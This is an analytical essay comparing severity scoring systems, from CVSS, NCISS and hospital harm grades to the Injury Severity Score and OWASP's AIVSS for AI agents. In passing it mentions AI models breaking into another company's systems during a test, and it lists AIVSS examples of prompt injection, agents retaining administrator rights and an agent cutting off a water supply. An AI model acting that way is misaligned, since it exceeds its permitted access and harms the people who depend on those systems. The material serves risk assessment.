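CVSS remains the usual standard. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), which compares four scoring systems on industrial networks, describes it as widely used in databases, security scanners and risk management. Koscinski and colleagues report that version 3 was still more common than version 4 in 2025. OWASP, a software security organisation, has extended CVSS to cover AI agents.

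The bigger change is in who calculates the scores. For years, many organisations simply used those from the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST staff analysed each new flaw. In early 2024 the staff fell badly behind. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw, citing a 263 per cent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. It now prioritises flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software NIST classes as critical. The database still lists the others, but NIST no longer analyses them automatically. It has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter has already provided one.

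The institution best known for publishing CVSS scores now sorts its own queue with yes-or-no conditions, because it can't sort flaws by a score that nobody has calculated yet. Any scheme that takes raters several minutes per case has this problem once reports come in fast enough. The median CVSS rating in Wunder's survey took five minutes, and at that speed one person would need more than 800 hours to score 10,000 AI incident reports. Raters therefore need a quick first check to decide which reports get a full rating.

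Vendors will also assign more of the scores for flaws in their own products. They know the software best but have an interest in the result. According to TechTarget, vendors have often complained that scores for their products were too high. Manion thought that some complaints were probably justified and others had a different motive, and called it "madness" to nudge a score across a band boundary to satisfy a compliance rule.

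### NCISS: a weighted score for incidents

For incidents, the US government has a separate scheme, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). CISA uses it to decide how urgently to respond when an organisation reports a cyberattack. Raters answer questions in eight categories:

- the effect on the organisation's ability to function
- what the attacker has been seen doing
- where in the network this happened
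- who the attacker seems to be
- what information was lost or exposed
- how hard it will be to recover
- how much other sectors depend on the victim
- the potential impact if the victim's services failed completely

NCISS assigns a number to each answer and a weight to each category. It adds up the weighted numbers, rescales the total to a 0–100 scale, and uses the result to set a priority level from Baseline to Emergency. The two thefts that used Heartbleed could therefore get quite different scores, as they should. NCISS also counts realised and potential harm in separate categories, though it then combines them into one number.

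A weighted average lets several moderate ratings outweigh one or two extreme ones. Suppose all eight categories had equal weight and ran from 0 to 100. An intrusion into a major power company's network, where the intruder has just entered and done nothing yet, might rate 100 for potential impact and for the dependence of other sectors, and 0 for everything else, which averages to 25. An attack on a mid-sized firm that rates 40 in every category averages 40 and ranks higher. CISA can reduce the problem by giving potential impact a large weight, but then even trivial incidents at a power company will rank fairly high. An escalation gate for intrusions at critical sites would move the power company intrusion up without also raising the trivial incidents.

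Nobody seems to have published a test of NCISS like the ones for CVSS, so it is hard to say whether two raters would give an incident the same score or whether high scores go to the incidents that turn out worst. AI incidents would add another difficulty, because one of the eight categories describes the attacker, which assumes there is one. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test, as Anthropic's models did, the rater has to decide whether to treat the agent, its developer or nobody as the attacker.

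## Hospital harm grades: rating what happened to the patient

Hospitals usually grade incidents with a simpler scheme than NCISS. When staff report a mistake, someone gives it a single grade for how much harm the patient actually suffered. Many hospitals have used this grade to decide which incidents to investigate.

### Four grading schemes

A widely used scale for medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body usually called NCC MERP. As NCC MERP (2022) explains, it adopted the index to classify errors by the severity of the outcome. There are nine categories:

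| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Something could have caused an error, but none occurred |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | It did no harm, but the patient needed extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that put the patient in hospital or kept them there longer |
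| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive, such as resuscitation |
| I | Death |

NCC MERP also publishes the index as a series of yes-or-no questions. For a patient who was harmed but survived, the rater first asks whether they needed treatment to stay alive, and then whether the harm is permanent. A patient who needs resuscitation and recovers completely therefore gets an H, one grade above the G given to a patient who goes deaf for life. Many people would rank these two cases the other way round, even though the letters look like an ordinal scale.

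The index doesn't require certainty that an error caused the harm. According to NCC MERP's *Two Decades*, the council widened categories E to I to cover errors that "may have contributed to or resulted in" harm.

The Harm Scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) covers all kinds of incidents, not just those involving medicines. Version 1.2 has five levels: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. The rater records separately whether the harm is temporary or permanent. Near misses go on a different part of the form and get no harm grade.

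The Safety Assessment Code, from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, combines severity with probability. Staff score each event twice, once for the harm it did and once for the harm it could have done. Both scores come from the same matrix, in which 3 is the most urgent:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
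| Uncommon | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix would give a remote catastrophe the lowest level. This matrix gives it the highest, so every event in the first column is escalated, however unlikely it is to recur. The bottom three rows are identical, so the probability rating matters only if the event is frequent, roughly several times a year. This removes most of the guesswork about likelihood, but an event expected every 18 months scores the same as one of the same severity expected every 20 years.

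An actual score of 3 requires a root cause analysis, a full investigation of how the event came about. A potential score of 3 normally does too, but if the event is a common type, such as a fall or medication error, the hospital may review it in a batch with others. Other health systems have their own versions of the code, and some reverse the numbering. In South Africa, 1 is the most serious. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*, a study of 16 facilities in the Western Cape, found that 18 per cent of 577 incidents reported in 2023 were coded 1, while 33 per cent caused harm.

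Clinical trials use a fourth scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which the US National Cancer Institute maintains. Its grades run from 1 (mild) through 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) and 4 (life-threatening) to 5 (death). Unlike the other scales, it describes each grade separately for each of several hundred kinds of event. In version 5, for example, a drop in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is grade 3 if the count is below 1,000 cells per cubic millimetre and grade 4 if it is below 500. Investigators judge separately whether the treatment caused the event, so doubt about the cause need not affect the grade.

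Trial reports usually give each patient's worst grade. A day of grade 3 diarrhoea therefore counts for more than six months of grade 2, although a patient might well prefer the single day of grade 3. Using the worst grade avoids arithmetic on ordinal grades, but it leaves out how long the harm lasted.

### One insulin overdose under three schemes

Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 units of insulin and a nurse injects 50. The patient's blood sugar falls and they are confused for an hour. Staff give them glucose and keep them in hospital for two extra days, and they recover completely. (This case is invented.)

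| Scheme | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | F | Temporary harm and a longer stay |
| AHRQ | Mild or moderate, temporary | Depends on how the rater sees the confusion |
| Safety Assessment Code, actual | 1 | A longer stay for one patient is "moderate", and this hospital sees such errors less than several times a year |
| Safety Assessment Code, potential | 3 | The dose could have killed the patient |

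On the AHRQ scale, mild harm covers minimal symptoms, as well as injuries that led only to extra treatment or a longer hospital stay. Moderate harm covers injuries that reduce a person's ability to function. An hour of confusion could reasonably be rated as either.

The two scores from the Safety Assessment Code are at opposite ends of its range, and both are correct. If the hospital decides what to investigate by the potential score, it has to look into why a nurse could draw up ten times the right dose, but if it uses the actual score, it won't.

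### How well raters agree

For the NCC MERP index, the usual reference is Forrey and colleagues (2007), *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors*. They recruited users of a national medication error database to grade 27 written scenarios. The 101 people who finished agreed with a kappa of 0.61, with a wide confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.81. They were volunteers from 550 people invited, so they may have been keener on the index than most of its users.

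Forrey and colleagues also tested whether better instructions help. They randomly assigned participants to use the index alone, a paper version of the yes-or-no questions, or a computer version. Agreement was no better with the questions than without them, so adding a decision tree may not make raters more consistent.

Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74. Some rise is expected when neighbouring categories merge. The value of the gain depends on whether anyone would have treated the merged categories differently.

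The results for the AHRQ scale are worse. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales in rating patient safety events*, invited 921 safety and quality managers at 89 organisations to grade scenarios in 2011. A year later, after the agency had revised the scale, they invited 13,280 managers at 102 organisations. Kappa was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60 per cent of respondents agreed on any one grade. Limiting the second survey's results to more experienced raters raised kappa only to 0.58.

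The revision mostly changed where on the scale raters disagreed. With the old version, they had trouble telling "temporary harm" from an injury that only needed additional treatment. The new version removed that boundary, but raters had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm.

Nurses who file the reports don't seem to agree on harm grades any better than the managers who read the reports. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues (2015) had nurses at an American cancer centre grade 10 scenarios with both versions of the scale. The nurses' grades were so inconsistent that the researchers doubted whether the hospital's reporting system gave an accurate picture of harm.

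*Reliability of adverse symptom event reporting by clinicians* (Thomas Atkinson and colleagues, 2012) tested the CTCAE on real patients. Two clinicians separately graded seven symptoms in each of 393 people with cancer at the same visit. Their agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation, ranged from just under 0.5 for vomiting to about 0.7 for nerve damage. So clinicians still disagree a lot even with detailed descriptions of each grade, at least for symptoms they learn about by asking. The patient may also give the two clinicians different answers. Clinicians should agree much more on grades based on a blood count, because a laboratory supplies the number.

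Small groups who train together can agree very closely. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a 2022 study of prescribing errors in children, pharmacists prepared by grading the same patient records and discussing their differences. Their kappa on the potential severity of errors was then at least 0.76, and it was 1.0 a year later. This is encouraging because potential harm ought to be harder to grade than realised harm. However, these were a few specialists using the same guidelines, and they could also have agreed because they had all learned the same mistake. A triage team could copy the method more easily than a national reporting system could.

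### Temporary or permanent, error or illness

Much of the disagreement is about whether an injury will last. The form has a field for this, although nobody can know the answer on the day of an incident. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), nurses graded both the severity and the duration of harm in several scenarios. When a patient got a drug by the wrong route, 128 nurses called the harm temporary and 146 called its duration unknown. For an abdominal infection, 125 chose permanent and 97 chose unknown.

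The nurses also split on severity:

| Scenario | Largest group | Next group |
|---|---|---|
| Drug given by the wrong route | Mild, 135 | Moderate, 74 |
| Allergic reaction to a contrast dye | Moderate, 131 | Severe, 115 |
| Infection in the abdomen | Severe, 143 | Sentinel event, 95 |
| Mislabelled specimen | Moderate, 110 | Sentinel event, 103 |

Hospitals call the most serious incidents "sentinel events." Three of the four splits are between neighbouring levels, but on the mislabelled specimen the nurses divided almost evenly between levels two steps apart, probably because some were thinking of what the mistake did and others of what it might lead to, such as an operation on the wrong patient.

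Raters also have to separate harm caused by an error from harm the illness would have caused anyway, which is often hard because hospital patients are already sick. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, reviewers sometimes couldn't decide between neighbouring points on a scale that ran from harm due to disease to harm due to treatment. The researchers suggest an all-or-none judgment instead, which would leave less room for disagreement.

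Even a yes-or-no question doesn't necessarily produce reliable ratings. For *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, published in 2026, GPs reviewed patient records and judged whether avoidable harm had occurred. They agreed on 92.9 per cent of 3,447 cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. Avoidable harm was so uncommon in these records that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 92 per cent.

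The same study compared the GPs' ratings with the research team's on 335 cases. They agreed on 69 per cent, with a kappa of 0.37. When they disagreed, it was often because both groups thought the care was poor but only the GPs thought it had harmed the patient.

AI incidents will raise the same question whenever a person was already unwell or in trouble. If someone's depression gets worse over months of talking to a chatbot, raters may know what the chatbot wrote but not how the person would have fared without it. Raters who agree that the replies were dangerous could still give the incident very different harm grades. It may be better to follow the CTCAE and grade the harm first, then separately record how likely the system is to have caused it.

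### The same error, graded by luck

The insulin overdose could have ended in other ways. The nurse's mistake is the same in every row below:

| What happens next | NCC MERP | AHRQ | Code, actual | Code, potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague notices before the injection | B | No grade (near miss) | 1 | 3 |
| Staff watch the patient's blood sugar closely, and it stays safe | D | No harm | 1 | 3 |
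| The patient is confused for an hour and stays two days longer | F | Mild or moderate | 1 | 3 |
| The patient has severe, permanent brain damage | G | Severe | 3 | 3 |
| The patient dies | I | Death | 3 | 3 |

The same dosing error can be graded anywhere from B to I on the NCC MERP index, depending on who was nearby, when the patient last ate and how soon somebody checked. The hospital can learn little from these circumstances about why a nurse drew up the wrong dose. If investigators take only cases graded G or worse, they will miss the same error whenever it does less harm.

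Hospitals need outcome grades to know how much harm their errors do. But people make a mistake when they use them to judge how bad an error was or how much there is to learn from it. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named it in a 1988 paper, in which students rated the same medical decision as better when the patient had lived.

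Doctors also let the outcome affect how they judge care. In 1991 the anaesthetist Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case came in two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

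An incident report depends on several people's judgment before anyone scores it for triage. Someone who sees a near miss as a minor lapse may describe it that way or not report it at all, and redefining the harm rating can't make up for missing reports.

Rating potential harm, as the Safety Assessment Code does, solves part of the problem. All five versions of the overdose get a potential score of 3, so which ones the hospital investigates no longer depends on luck. But many medication errors could kill someone under bad enough circumstances, so a hospital that applies this literally will have too many 3s to investigate. This is presumably why the department lets its hospitals review common types of event in batches.

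Some users of the NCC MERP index have tried to make it cover potential harm as well as actual harm. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a 2026 study from Pakistan, cites the index but rates each problem as minor, moderate or severe according to the harm it could cause. Potential harm is reasonable to measure, but the near-miss overdose would be rated severe on this version and B on the original. Anyone comparing results from two hospitals that both "use NCC MERP" would need to check which kind of harm each had rated.

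### England ends the severity threshold

From 2010 to 2023, hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) had to investigate every "Serious Incident". In practice, the criteria concentrated on harmful outcomes, such as an unexpected or avoidable death or injury, according to *Closing investigations* (Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues, 2025). An event could in principle also qualify because there was a lot to learn from it. A hospital had 72 hours to decide whether an incident qualified, and usually 60 working days to finish the investigation.

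Mesinioti and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals and other services) about how this had worked. One interviewee's trust had reported 44 serious pressure ulcers in a year. Each ulcer needed its own report, and the reports often found the same five or six contributing factors. The interviewee asked why anyone should take staff away from patients to write down what the trust already knew.

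Less dramatic patterns could escape attention. Another interviewee gave the example of a ward that suddenly has 30 falls in a month. That is a strong sign that something has changed, but the rule assesses each incident separately, so if none of the falls causes a serious injury, none crosses the threshold.

The researchers conclude that the policy made investigations depend partly on chance, since the worst outcomes don't reliably come from the worst underlying problems. Their evidence is what staff remembered and chose to say when the policy was already on its way out, so it doesn't show how often important failures went unexamined. It does explain how the policy, which was meant to encourage learning, could use up the time available for it.

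The policy's designers had anticipated some of these problems. A copy of the old framework published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, includes a warning about fixed lists of serious incidents. According to the warning, staff tend not to investigate events that aren't on a list, and tend to investigate some events fully because they match a description, even though they don't need it.

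NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, first published in August 2022, abolished the "Serious Incident" category and its threshold. Its main stated reason is that organisations have limited resources for responding to incidents and were spending them on repeated investigations triggered by "subjective thresholds and definitions of harm". Near misses count as incidents under the framework (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*), and with no severity threshold to cross, they can get a full investigation.

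Each trust now writes a plan for the next 12 to 18 months. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) divides the work into four steps:

1. Go through incident records, complaints, past investigations and other data, including data on inequalities between groups of patients.
2. Agree on a list of the main safety issues, with patients and regulators among those consulted.
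3. Find out what improvement work is already under way on each issue.
4. Decide how to respond to each type of incident.

Whether to investigate depends largely on how much is left to learn. If nobody understands why a type of incident happens and little is being done about it, the trust should investigate. If the trust understands the causes and is already working on them, it should put its effort into the improvements. It may then just record each new incident and talk to the people affected, as long as it checks that the improvements are working. The trust with 44 pressure ulcers could run one improvement programme instead of writing 44 reports.

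Hospitals also have quicker responses than an investigation. In a "swarm huddle", staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened. An "after action review" is a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened instead and why.

The framework still requires trusts to investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care. This escalation gate depends on judging whether the care or the illness was responsible, which raters find very difficult. By contrast, the guide's September 2025 version no longer requires a full investigation of "Never Events", a national list of supposedly preventable incidents such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, though trusts must still respond to them.

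### Objections and evidence since the change

Lawyers and coroners have been the most prominent critics. Lester Aldridge, a law firm that handles medical negligence claims, predicted that trusts would resist investigating anything outside the framework, leaving families without answers. The firm stands to benefit from investigations that produce evidence for claims, but families may want answers whether or not they sue.

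Coroners, who investigate unexpected deaths in England, have raised more specific complaints. They publish a report when they think a failing could cause further deaths. *The impact of the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (Viggers, Evans and Newbold, 2026) reviewed the nine such reports that had mentioned the framework. Five raised concerns that a trust had not started an appropriate investigation. Bevan Brittan's *Patient Safety Incidence Response Framework PSIRF implementation to impact* quotes one coroner who blamed "a failure in governance" because the trust had not identified a death as worth investigating.

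Nine reports are not many for a service that records more than 2 million safety events a year, and four of them came from one coroner about one trust. Coroners also write these reports only when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show whether trusts miss more cases than before. Still, Viggers and colleagues sensibly conclude from them that trusts need clearly defined, consistently applied criteria for when they must investigate, and a way to review the first decision when new information arrives. Even if those criteria weren't levels of harm, they would restore some of the old threshold's predictability.

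Part of the dispute is about what an investigation is for. A coroner has to establish how a particular person died. The framework's reviews deliberately exclude blame and cause of death, because their purpose is to find weaknesses in the system. NHS England's *PSIRF and coronial processes* says that coroners should therefore get evidence of causation by other means. This position is consistent, but it means funding more than one inquiry into the same death.

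The most useful evidence on how the change is going comes from *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, published in October 2025 by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. It draws on HSSIB's training courses and its reviews of hospitals' reports. Staff like having a choice of responses, and they now use after action reviews for many incidents that would once have led to an investigation. Some trusts have hired dedicated investigators, but others have invested so little that staff attended the training in their own time.

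HSSIB also asks NHS England for practical guidance on how to choose the right response to an incident. So three years after the threshold was removed, people still weren't sure what to use in its place. In its published reply, NHS England promises work on training, oversight, inquests and the framework's tools, but doesn't separately answer that request.

It is still unknown whether patients are any safer. An independent evaluation reported that the 17 organisations that tried the framework early mostly supported it. A larger national study began in May 2022 and, according to THIS Institute, was due to end in summer 2025. Two of its papers, Mesinioti's and *Powerless or Powerful* (July 2026), describe practice under the old policy. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, which compares old and new investigation reports in mental health care, notes that there has been little research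 on whether investigations lead to improvements that reduce harm. The old system lacks that evidence too.

The English approach may appeal to a triage team because it stops familiar incidents from crowding out new ones. It requires a good record of what has already been investigated, and someone with the authority to decide that a problem is understood. A hospital with decades of data on falls is more likely to have both than a company whose AI agents started doing something new last month. The guide tells trusts to consider a response when an incident outside the plan reveals an unexpected level of risk, but a much larger share of incidents might fall under that exception in AI.

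### The Injury Severity Score: squaring the grades

All the schemes above either give a patient a single grade or look up a combination in a table. A well-known score in trauma medicine instead does arithmetic on ordinal grades. It is probably the strongest argument for doing so, because its designers checked it against deaths.

Susan Baker and colleagues introduced the Injury Severity Score in 1974. It starts from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical), with a 6 for injuries that nobody is expected to survive. The rater takes the worst injury in each of six body regions, keeps the three highest grades, squares them and adds them up:

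$$ISS = a^2 + b^2 + c^2$$

A driver with a grade 4 chest injury, a grade 3 broken leg and a grade 1 facial injury scores 4² + 3² + 1² = 26. Three grade 5 injuries give the maximum score of 75, and any grade 6 injury also sets the score to 75.

Baker and colleagues based the squaring on records of more than 2,000 people injured in road crashes, including those who died. The death rate rose faster than the grade of the worst injury, so a score should not treat a 5 as only slightly worse than a 4. Among people whose worst injuries had the same grade, those with serious injuries elsewhere in the body were more likely to die. Squaring was a simple way to give the worst injury most of the weight while still counting the others, and the resulting score tracked survival well.

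Some invented patients show what squaring changes:

| Grades of the three worst regions | Worst grade | Plain sum | Injury Severity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4, 3 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

Simply adding injury grades ranks a patient with one critical injury below a patient with three moderate ones. Squaring the grades before adding them reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. One grade 5 injury scores 25, the same as a grade 4 and a grade 3 injury together (16 + 9), and three grade 3 injuries score higher, at 27.

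The formula makes ties like this unavoidable, because the 55 possible sets of grades (leaving aside grade 6) produce only 44 different scores. Russell and colleagues reported in 2004 that patients with the same score died at different rates depending on which grades had produced it, and called this "a significant flaw". Kilgo, Osler and Meredith had found in 2003 that a patient's single worst injury predicted death better than scores that combined several injuries. Using only the worst injury, the simplest aggregation rule, may therefore work better than the formula for this purpose.

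Another weakness, easier to repair, is that the score counts only one injury per body region, so a second grade 4 wound in the abdomen adds nothing. In 1997 Osler, Baker and Long proposed the New Injury Severity Score, which uses the three worst injuries wherever they are. A patient with two grade 4 injuries to the abdomen and a grade 1 cut on the arm then scores 16 + 16 + 1 = 33 instead of 16 + 1 = 17. The revised score predicted survival better in the two groups of patients they tested, but a single grade 5 injury still scores the same as a grade 4 and a grade 3 together.

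Researchers could find all these faults because trauma units treat thousands of patients and know which of them died. Nobody could have settled by argument whether a 5 is worse than a 4 and a 3 together. The same kind of question arises whenever people use the risk priority number to rank two failures, but they usually have no outcomes to check the answer against.

Even a well-tested formula may give a result too late for triage. Doctors can't work out the Injury Severity Score until they have found all the injuries, which may take scans, surgery or an autopsy. It is used mainly for research and for comparing how well hospitals do with similar patients. Ambulance crews instead decide who needs a trauma centre using signs they can check in a minute or two, such as very low blood pressure or a stab wound to the chest. Any one of these signs can be enough to take a patient there.

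## The OWASP score for AI agents: CVSS plus ratings of autonomy

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security organisation OWASP, lets security teams score flaws in AI agents. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom and power the agent has. The Injury Severity Score could be checked against thousands of patients, but nobody has a comparable record for AI agents.

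OWASP presented a draft of the scoring system at a conference in 2025 and expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). The project's leader announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026), and it still seems to be the latest version in December. Similar schemes are appearing for other AI problems, such as a CVSS-style proposal for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

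AIVSS rates flaws, not incidents, and mostly assumes that an attacker is exploiting them. OWASP's separate top ten list of risks for agents includes rogue agents, but AIVSS treats them as the result of other failures, such as weak access control, and doesn't score them separately. To score one of Anthropic's break-ins, a rater would first have to identify the weakness that let the model reach another company's systems, then decide whether a break-in by the model counts as an attack on that weakness. That decision can change the score a lot.

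### Ten factors and an uplift

A rater first works out the flaw's score under CVSS version 4. Next, the rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, where 0.5 means that a characteristic is present but limited:

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a database |
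| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain-language instructions drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on many signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary a lot, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Logs explain every decision | Nobody can tell why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles |
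| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works in a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The formula uses it to calculate an uplift, which closes part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

$$\text{Uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{\text{factor sum}}{10} \times \text{threat multiplier}$$

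$$\text{AIVSS} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{uplift}) \times \text{mitigation factor}$$

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if the defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS. Under the definitions used for triage, the result measures risk, because two of its inputs concern how likely an attack is to happen or succeed.

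Three invented cases show the calculation before any mitigation:

| Flaw | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a powerful agent, with a published demonstration | 4.0 | 8 | 6 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 4.66 | 8.7 (High) |
| In a simple agent, with attacks under way | 7.0 | 1 | 3 × 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.30 | 7.3 (High) |
| In the powerful agent, with no known exploit | 4.0 | 8 | 6 × 0.8 × 0.50 = 2.40 | 6.4 (Medium) |

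The powerful agent's flaw ranks above the simple agent's, even though its CVSS score is three points lower and nobody has attacked it yet. Without the published demonstration, it would rank below the simple agent's flaw.

### The case for raising the score

OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the damage a flaw can do. Its example is an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database and has a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could also read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. With a factor sum of 8 and a published demonstration, the flaw's score in the agent rises to 9.6.

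The reasoning is sound, though limited, and it helps in choosing a fix. If most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises limiting the agent, for instance by removing some of its tools, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. This advice suits prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, because nobody has a complete patch for it.

CVSS version 4 already rates harm to other systems, and OWASP tells raters to consider every system the agent can reach through its tools and its contacts with other agents. The same connections count again under the "tools" and "multi-agent" factors. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's link to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also contributes to a rating of 1 on both factors.

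### What the formula does to the CVSS score

Before mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. If *k* is the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier, then:

$$\text{AIVSS} = (1 - k) \times \text{CVSS} + k \times 10$$

When all ten factors have their maximum rating and attackers are exploiting the flaw, *k* is 1 and the CVSS score no longer affects the result. Every exploited flaw in such an agent scores 10, whether it exposes one harmless file or gives an attacker control of the whole system.

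Few agents would get a 1 on everything, but the effect is already strong at lower levels. A factor sum of 8 with a published demonstration makes *k* 0.776, so the CVSS score has less than a quarter of the weight:

| CVSS score | AIVSS score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 9.0 | 9.8 |

Every flaw in this agent is rated at least High, and any flaw with a CVSS score of 5.4 or more is rated Critical. Taken literally, the formula gives a High rating even to a flaw with no impact, which CVSS scores as 0. An organisation might reasonably treat any flaw in such an agent as an emergency, but the severity bands would be little help in deciding which to fix first.

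If the factors describe the agent, all its flaws have the same factor sum, so the uplift can change the CVSS order of two flaws only if they belong to different agents or their exploits differ in maturity. But in its examples, OWASP sometimes rates a factor 0 because it is irrelevant to the particular flaw, which gives raters another judgment to disagree about.

All ten factors also count equally. Suppose one agent runs live systems on its own with powerful tools, but follows fixed rules, logs everything and has no memory. It gets a 1 for autonomy, a 1 for tools and nothing else. A chatbot that can only answer questions gets 0.5 for language and a 1 each for non-determinism, opacity and persistence. If each has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a published demonstration, the agent's flaw scores 6.8 and the chatbot's scores 7.4. (In practice the agent's flaw might well have a higher CVSS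 score, so here the double counting would help.)

### Dangers that nobody has exploited yet

The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift, so it matters most for flaws that are dangerous mainly because of what the agent can do. The powerful agent's flaw scores 2.3 points lower with no known exploit than with a published demonstration. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9, the difference is only 0.2. A theoretical flaw with a CVSS score much below 8 can't reach Critical, even if all ten factors have the maximum rating.

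OWASP's own reasoning suggests that giving priority to attacks that are already happening makes less sense for agents than for ordinary software, where most flaws never attract an attacker. OWASP sets the multiplier for a published demonstration almost as high as for an active attack because many attacks on agents need only plain language, and because AI can turn a demonstration, or just a description of a flaw, into a working attack. If a description is enough, a flaw with "no known exploit" could also be turned into an attack easily, and it is hard to see why that rating should halve the uplift.

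"No known exploit" may also mean that nobody has looked. FMEA has a similar problem when a team takes a lack of observed failures as evidence that failures are rare.

The mitigation factor can lower a score even further, because it multiplies the whole score. Strong defences have a factor of 0.67, which limits any flaw to 6.7, a Medium, while partial defences limit it to 8.3. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but its tool misuse example would drop from 9.9 to 6.6 with strong defences, well below the CVSS score of 9.4. The final score therefore depends heavily on who decides that the defences are strong, which will often be the organisation that built them. OWASP does ask for evidence that the defences work under real conditions, and says that the 0.67 is provisional.

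### Ten worked examples and a survey

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten categories. It also surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025 about which categories are the most severe:

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | Category's place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
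| Agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | First |
| Tampered software library takes over the host computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Middle |
| One message sends a chain of agents into error states | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Low |
| Deepfake extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Agent shuts off a city's water supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Top three |
| Insider poisons an agent's reference data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
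| Agents' logs are missing or wrong | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Low |
| Attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving wrong answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Top three |

The CVSS scores cover all four bands, from Low to Critical. After the uplift, seven of the ten are Critical and the other three are High. The uplift mostly pushes the scores closer together. It reverses the order of only one pair, the chain of errors and the deepfake, although OWASP says it can reshuffle the order significantly.

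AIVSS ranks the loss of a city's water supply below the extortion of one executive. It has no rating for how many people a failure hurts, and the example's CVSS ratings score harm beyond the agent's own system as zero.

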